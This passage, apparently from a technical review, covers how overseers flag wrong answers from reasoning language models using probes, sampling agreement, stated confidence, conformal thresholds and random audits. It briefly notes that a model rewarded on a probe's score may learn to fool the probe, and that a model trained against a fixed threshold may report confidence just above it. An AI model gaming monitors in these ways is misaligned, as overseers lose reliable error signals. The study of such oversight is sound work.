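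Developers also keep training their models, which changes the activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes still work after further training. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, rather than wrong answers, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, one trained on a reasoning model's traces and one trained to follow instructions.

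The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. One reason is that rotation by these angles removes little of the separation. If rotation were the only cause of lost accuracy, a probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 87% at 30 degrees. The probes kept more than this on the models that had learned from reasoning traces, probably because some of the rotation was in directions that the probe ignores.

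The probes' thresholds transferred less well than their rankings to the successor models trained on reasoning traces. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the successors, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%. An overseer who reuses a probe should therefore reset its threshold for each new version of the model.

Probes of correctness may be less durable than probes for harmful requests, because training changes which questions a model gets right but not which requests are harmful. Kirin found that probes trained to rank candidate answers from public datasets worked almost as well on sister models. But in a test on only 16 questions, the same probes performed at or below chance when predicting which of a model's own answers were right.

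Probes remain largely untested on models trained with reinforcement learning, the usual training method for reasoning models. Tsatsos left these models out because the available ones had barely changed from their base versions. If a developer uses a probe's score as a reward, the model may also learn to fool the probe.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without writing anything. An ordinary model turns its activations into a token at each step and reads that token back. A continuous-thought model skips the token and feeds the activations straight back as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes this as

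$$h_t=F(x,e_1,\dots,e_t),\qquad e_{t+1}=g(h_t)$$

where $x$ is the question, $h_t$ is the latent thought at step $t$, and $g$ passes it on, sometimes after a learned transformation. Two well-known examples are Coconut, whose training gradually replaces written steps with latent ones, and CODI, which learns to compress written reasoning into latent thoughts. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes the lack of a readable trace as a safety concern. An overseer of such a model can't look for specific doubts or count hedging words, which makes probes more valuable.

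Some evidence suggests that these probes work. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) trained a small classifier to predict from a model's latent thoughts whether its answer would be right, and found the thoughts highly predictive on mathematics and programming problems. Using several steps worked better than using one. In looped models, which also do extra computation between tokens, probes similarly become more accurate over successive loops. When Kirin used a probe on an early layer to pick the best of several candidate answers, it succeeded 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, compared with 28% by chance.

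But the model may not work out its answer in the latent thoughts. According to *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), earlier studies found that removing the latent thoughts from Coconut and CODI changed accuracy little, especially on logic problems. A probe that predicts errors from such thoughts may be detecting how hard the question is.

In models that follow the formula above, no latent step involves a random choice. Every answer sampled for a question therefore follows the same latent thoughts, and a probe of those thoughts gives right and wrong answers to that question the same score. Token probability becomes useful again, because with no sampled trace between the question and the answer, the answer's probability is once more $P(a \mid x)$, as in a model that answers directly.

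## Deciding what to review when the signals disagree

An overseer can turn a probability into a decision by comparing two costs. Suppose an accepted error costs $L$, a review costs $r$, and the reviewer corrects every error. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, accepting it costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Reviewing it costs $r$ either way, so review is cheaper when

$$(1-p)L>r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<1-\frac{r}{L}$$

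With $L=100$ and $r=5$, the threshold is 0.95. The rule follows classical theory on when a system should reject an input instead of classifying it. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) cites a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, among others, for this theory.

The rule treats $p$ as the true probability that an answer is correct, so poor calibration costs money. At a stated confidence of 0.95, accepting an answer and reviewing it both appear to cost 5. But if only 80% of such answers are right, accepting one costs 20 on average, which is 15 more than reviewing it.

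Calibration matters less when the number of reviews is fixed and all errors do about the same harm, because the overseer then only needs to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. If some errors do more harm than others, the overseer also needs calibrated probabilities. For example, an answer with a 2% chance of error should be checked before one with a 10% chance if its error would do ten times as much harm.

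Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewed answer still has a chance $e$ of being wrong, the threshold falls to $1-e-r/L$, which is 0.91 for $e=0.04$. If the reviewer is wrong more often than the model on the answers sent for review, review does harm even when $r=0$.

Ding found a case of this when simulating a system that sent low-agreement questions to a larger model. At its best, the system got 36% of GPQA questions right, compared with 34% when it sent questions at random. Using the mid-sized model of the three for every question got 40%. Agreement was slightly better than chance for selecting which questions to pass on, but the largest model, GPT-4.1, was no better at answering them.

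### Ranking and calibration compared

The largest comparison of signals on reasoning models is *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* by Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026). They collected 347,496 traces from six open-weight models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained their estimators on questions from ten datasets and tested them on six others covering medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. The table averages the results over models and test datasets. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that each method classed as wrong.

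| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 | 0.307 | 14% |
| Probe of single passages (Zhang and colleagues' method) | 0.598 | 0.197 | 0.251 | 39% |
| Model reading token-probability statistics | 0.639 | 0.178 | 0.222 | 42% |
| Model reading activations from the whole trace | 0.653 | 0.165 | 0.222 | 45% |
| Text classifier | 0.672 | 0.160 | 0.217 | 29% |
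| Text classifier that also models the trace's structure | 0.670 | 0.148 | 0.211 | 28% |

The method that ranked answers best was not the best calibrated, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration. Their figures suggest a milder trade-off, since the two text classifiers differ by only 0.002 in AUROC. An overseer who chose the better-calibrated one would lose almost nothing in ranking. Stated confidence was the worst calibrated and close to the worst at ranking.

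The last column matters more in practice. The text classifiers ranked answers best but flagged fewer than a third of the errors, because a good ranking only catches errors if the cut-off is in the right place. The ranking was also weak, since even the best method ranked a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time.

The comparison favours the trained methods on calibration because they were trained on graded answers and stated confidence was not. It also capped responses at 4,096 tokens, well below the average that Althoubi's Qwen3 models used when reasoning, so some wrong answers may come from traces that the cap cut off. The comparison omits sampling agreement because it would have taken too much compute.

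Del and colleagues compared agreement across runs with stated confidence on three reasoning models that could write up to 60,000 tokens. The table gives AUROC. When they used several runs, they averaged the stated confidence over the runs that gave the majority answer.

| Tasks | Stated, 1 run | Stated, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Both, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
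| Other science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

On average, combining stated confidence with agreement between runs worked better with two runs than either signal alone did with eight, but the results varied widely by subject. On law questions, stated confidence from one run had an AUROC of only 0.574, and using both signals with two runs raised it to 0.654. On AIME problems, agreement between two runs ranked answers much better than stated confidence did (0.826 against 0.672), although there were only 60 problems.

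Del and colleagues did not measure calibration. Wang and colleagues measured both ranking and calibration for Qwen3-8B after training with the Brier-based reward. On familiar mathematics, averaging the stated confidence over the runs that gave the majority answer had the best ranking performance of the three methods (AUROC 0.854, against 0.824 for the plain stated number) but the worst calibration (ECE 0.176, against 0.145). On unfamiliar tasks, all three methods had an ECE of about 0.31.

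*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling-based signals mainly by AUROC because a raw vote share isn't the probability that an answer is correct. An overseer who wants to apply the cost rule to agreement first has to use graded answers to estimate how often answers with each vote share are correct.

### Combining signals and moving them to new models

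Signals often disagree about the same answer, as Gani and colleagues' three estimates did on identical traces. Del and colleagues' result suggests averaging the signals, but Althoubi found that a fitted combination of six signals gave no overall benefit on new benchmarks. The combination beat agreement alone by 0.012 AUROC across all five benchmarks, including the one used for fitting. On the other four, the average change was −0.0003, and the combination did worse than agreement alone for five of the eight models.

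The number of samples doesn't explain the difference, because adding stated confidence still raised Del and colleagues' AUROC for mathematics from 0.794 to 0.884 with eight samples. The choice of signals may explain it, since Althoubi's six signals did not include a stated numerical confidence. The weighting may also matter. Althoubi learned the weights from one benchmark, while Del and colleagues weighted their two signals equally and found that almost any other split worked just as well. Neither study separates the effect of signal choice from that of weighting.

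Results from models that don't reason before answering are closer to Althoubi's. Kotte fitted combinations of up to six scores, which raised AUROC by an average of 0.004. When no individual score met an error target, no combination met it either.

A cautious overseer could review an answer whenever any signal looks bad, which is close to an option Hobelsberger and colleagues mention for high-risk uses. This lets fewer errors through but sends more correct answers to review. Graded past answers can show whether the extra reviews are worthwhile. Suppose all eight samples agree but the model states only 60% confidence. If 8% of past answers with that pattern were wrong, accepting one costs 8 on average and a review costs 5, so the overseer should review it. If only 3% were wrong, the overseer should accept it despite the low stated confidence.

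A combination fitted on one model may also fail on another. Althoubi fitted one on each of three model families and tested it on the other two. In five of the six tests, the AUROC was between 0.806 and 0.864, close to the 0.819 to 0.870 that the combinations reached on their own families. The combination fitted on Gemma 3 reached 0.728 on Qwen3.

Calibration transferred between models much less well than ranking did. On Olmo 3, the combination fitted on Gemma 3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for the combination fitted on Olmo 3 itself. An overseer who changes models can often still use the old combination to rank answers for review, but should set a new threshold.

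### Setting a threshold from graded answers

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a signal's ability to rank errors doesn't by itself guarantee an error rate among accepted answers. To get that guarantee, the overseer needs a graded sample. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines the two quantities to balance. Coverage is the share of answers the system accepts, and selective risk is the average loss among accepted answers, which here is their error rate.

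Suppose an overseer grades a few hundred answers and wants at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong. The table shows three possible thresholds. The last column is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true error rate that would still give a 10% chance of seeing so few errors.

| Accept at or above | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 3.8% |
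| 0.95 | 150 | 3 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 0.90 | 220 | 9 | 4.1% | 6.4% |

The observed error rate at a threshold of 0.90 looks safe, but its upper confidence bound is above 5%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 brings the bound below 5%. Even with no errors, the overseer would need at least 45 accepted answers to get a bound that low.

Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the bound needs a correction. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) by default divides the permitted 10% chance of failure among all the thresholds, and accepts nothing if none of them passes. In the example, this raises the bounds for 0.99 and 0.95 to about 5.5%, so every threshold fails and the overseer must grade more answers. Kotte avoids the correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from the strictest down, and stopping at the first failure.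 This would select 0.95.

These procedures are conformal methods, which use graded examples to bound an error without assuming anything about how the signal works. Some conformal methods guarantee only that a set of several responses will contain at least one acceptable one, but the error that matters here is the error rate among accepted answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes two methods that control this rate, COIN and LEC.

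Even then, the bound applies to the average error rate across all accepted answers. If a system accepts 900 arithmetic answers with an error rate of 1% and 100 legal answers with an error rate of 30%, only 3.9% of the accepted answers are wrong. An overseer who cares about legal answers needs a separate graded sample of them.

The cost rule is also stricter than a bound on the average error rate. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 in the example adds 70 answers, of which 6 are wrong. Accepting one of these 70 answers costs 8.6 on average, so the overseer should review them even though the overall error rate stays below 5%.

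Some targets are out of reach however good the signal is. If a share $\mu$ of all answers is wrong and the target is $\alpha$, Kotte shows that the system must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of its answers. This minimum assumes that every withheld answer is wrong. A team with a thousand answers, a hundred of them wrong, would need at least 53 checks to reach a 5% error rate. With fifty checks, even a perfect signal would leave 50 errors among 950 answers, or 5.3%.

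Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, using models that did not reason first. Only 51 to 80 of them, depending on the type of bound, yielded a threshold that met the target. The rest failed mostly because the models were wrong too often. None of the thresholds found exceeded its target on the test data in the main run.

### When the model or the task changes

The bound assumes that the graded answers and the future ones are random draws from the same source. A model update breaks this assumption because it changes both the answers and the signals, and a new kind of question breaks it too. The formula still produces a bound in these cases, but that bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

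Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, with a target of 10% errors among accepted answers. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new questions, so any method that met the target would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers.

*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests watching for drift over a moving window of recent cases and recalibrating when the drift becomes too large. Recalibrating takes little computation but requires newly graded answers.

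Another approach updates the bound continuously, so that it holds at every point in a stream of answers. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) does this for models that keep training between rounds. In 16 tests with deliberately unfavourable orderings of questions, standard conformal risk control exceeded its risk target in four, and the continuous method in none. But the continuous method accepted no answers in nine of the 16 tests, and the experiments relied on an automatic checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

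These methods depend on which outcomes they receive. Kotte proves that if a system receives outcomes only for accepted answers, no procedure that accepts any answers can guarantee the target under every possible change. A method given every outcome met the target in all 16 transfers. Human review usually has the opposite gap, because the overseer grades the doubtful answers and never learns whether the accepted ones were right. If developers also train the model against a fixed threshold, the model may learn to report confidence just above that threshold.

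### Random audits

An overseer can close this gap by grading some accepted answers at random, without regard to any signal. If a share $q$ of the accepted answers is wrong, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one error is $1-(1-q)^n$. For a 95% chance, the overseer needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

| True error rate among accepted answers | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
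| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

One error doesn't show that the error rate is too high, since an overseer who tolerates 5% expects to find some. To tell 5% from 20%, they could audit 50 answers and raise an alarm at six or more errors. This test would give a false alarm about 4% of the time if the true rate were 5%, and would detect a true rate of 20% about 95% of the time.

With the costs above, 50 audits cost 250. If answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, the overseer loses an average of 15 by accepting one instead of reviewing it. An alarm that leads them to review such answers would therefore recover the cost of the audits after 17 reviews.

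Random audits can also find errors that every signal misses, because they are as likely to select a confidently wrong answer as any other. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of GPQA questions for every participant who tried them, so more samples would not have exposed these errors. Audits also provide new graded answers for resetting the threshold.

Audits do need a grader who can tell whether an answer is right. Otherwise they measure only how often reviewers approve.

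### The signals side by side

| Signal | Access needed | Cost | What it measures | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | Token probabilities, which OpenAI withholds when its models reason | Almost none | How strongly the trace implies the answer | Stays near 1 when the trace has settled on a wrong answer |
| Sampling agreement | Output text | One full run per sample | How often the model reaches the same answer | Repeated errors look like right answers |
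| Agreement with another model | Output text from both models | At least one run of the second model | Whether two models reach the same answer | Models share some errors |
| Trace length | A count of reasoning tokens | None | How much the model wrote, which often rises with difficulty | Has no common scale across tasks or models |
| Hedging and tone | The full trace | A word count, or a second model to rate each step | How hesitant the trace sounds | Hedging mostly tracks length, and training can change tone without changing confidence |
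| Text classifier | The full trace and graded answers | Training, then one pass over each trace | Patterns in the text that accompany errors | Can rank well but miss most errors at a poor cut-off |
| Stated confidence | Output text | A few extra tokens | Some evidence of correctness, mixed with readiness to stand behind the answer | Usually too high, and sensitive to the rating format |
| Stated confidence trained with a scoring rule | Control of training and graded answers | A training run | The chance of being right on familiar tasks | Calibration worsens on unfamiliar tasks |
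| Probe | Activations and graded answers | Training, then very little per answer | Information in the activations that predicts correctness | May detect hard questions instead of wrong answers |
| Random audit | A reliable grader | One review per audited answer | The actual error rate | Can't show which of the unaudited answers are wrong |
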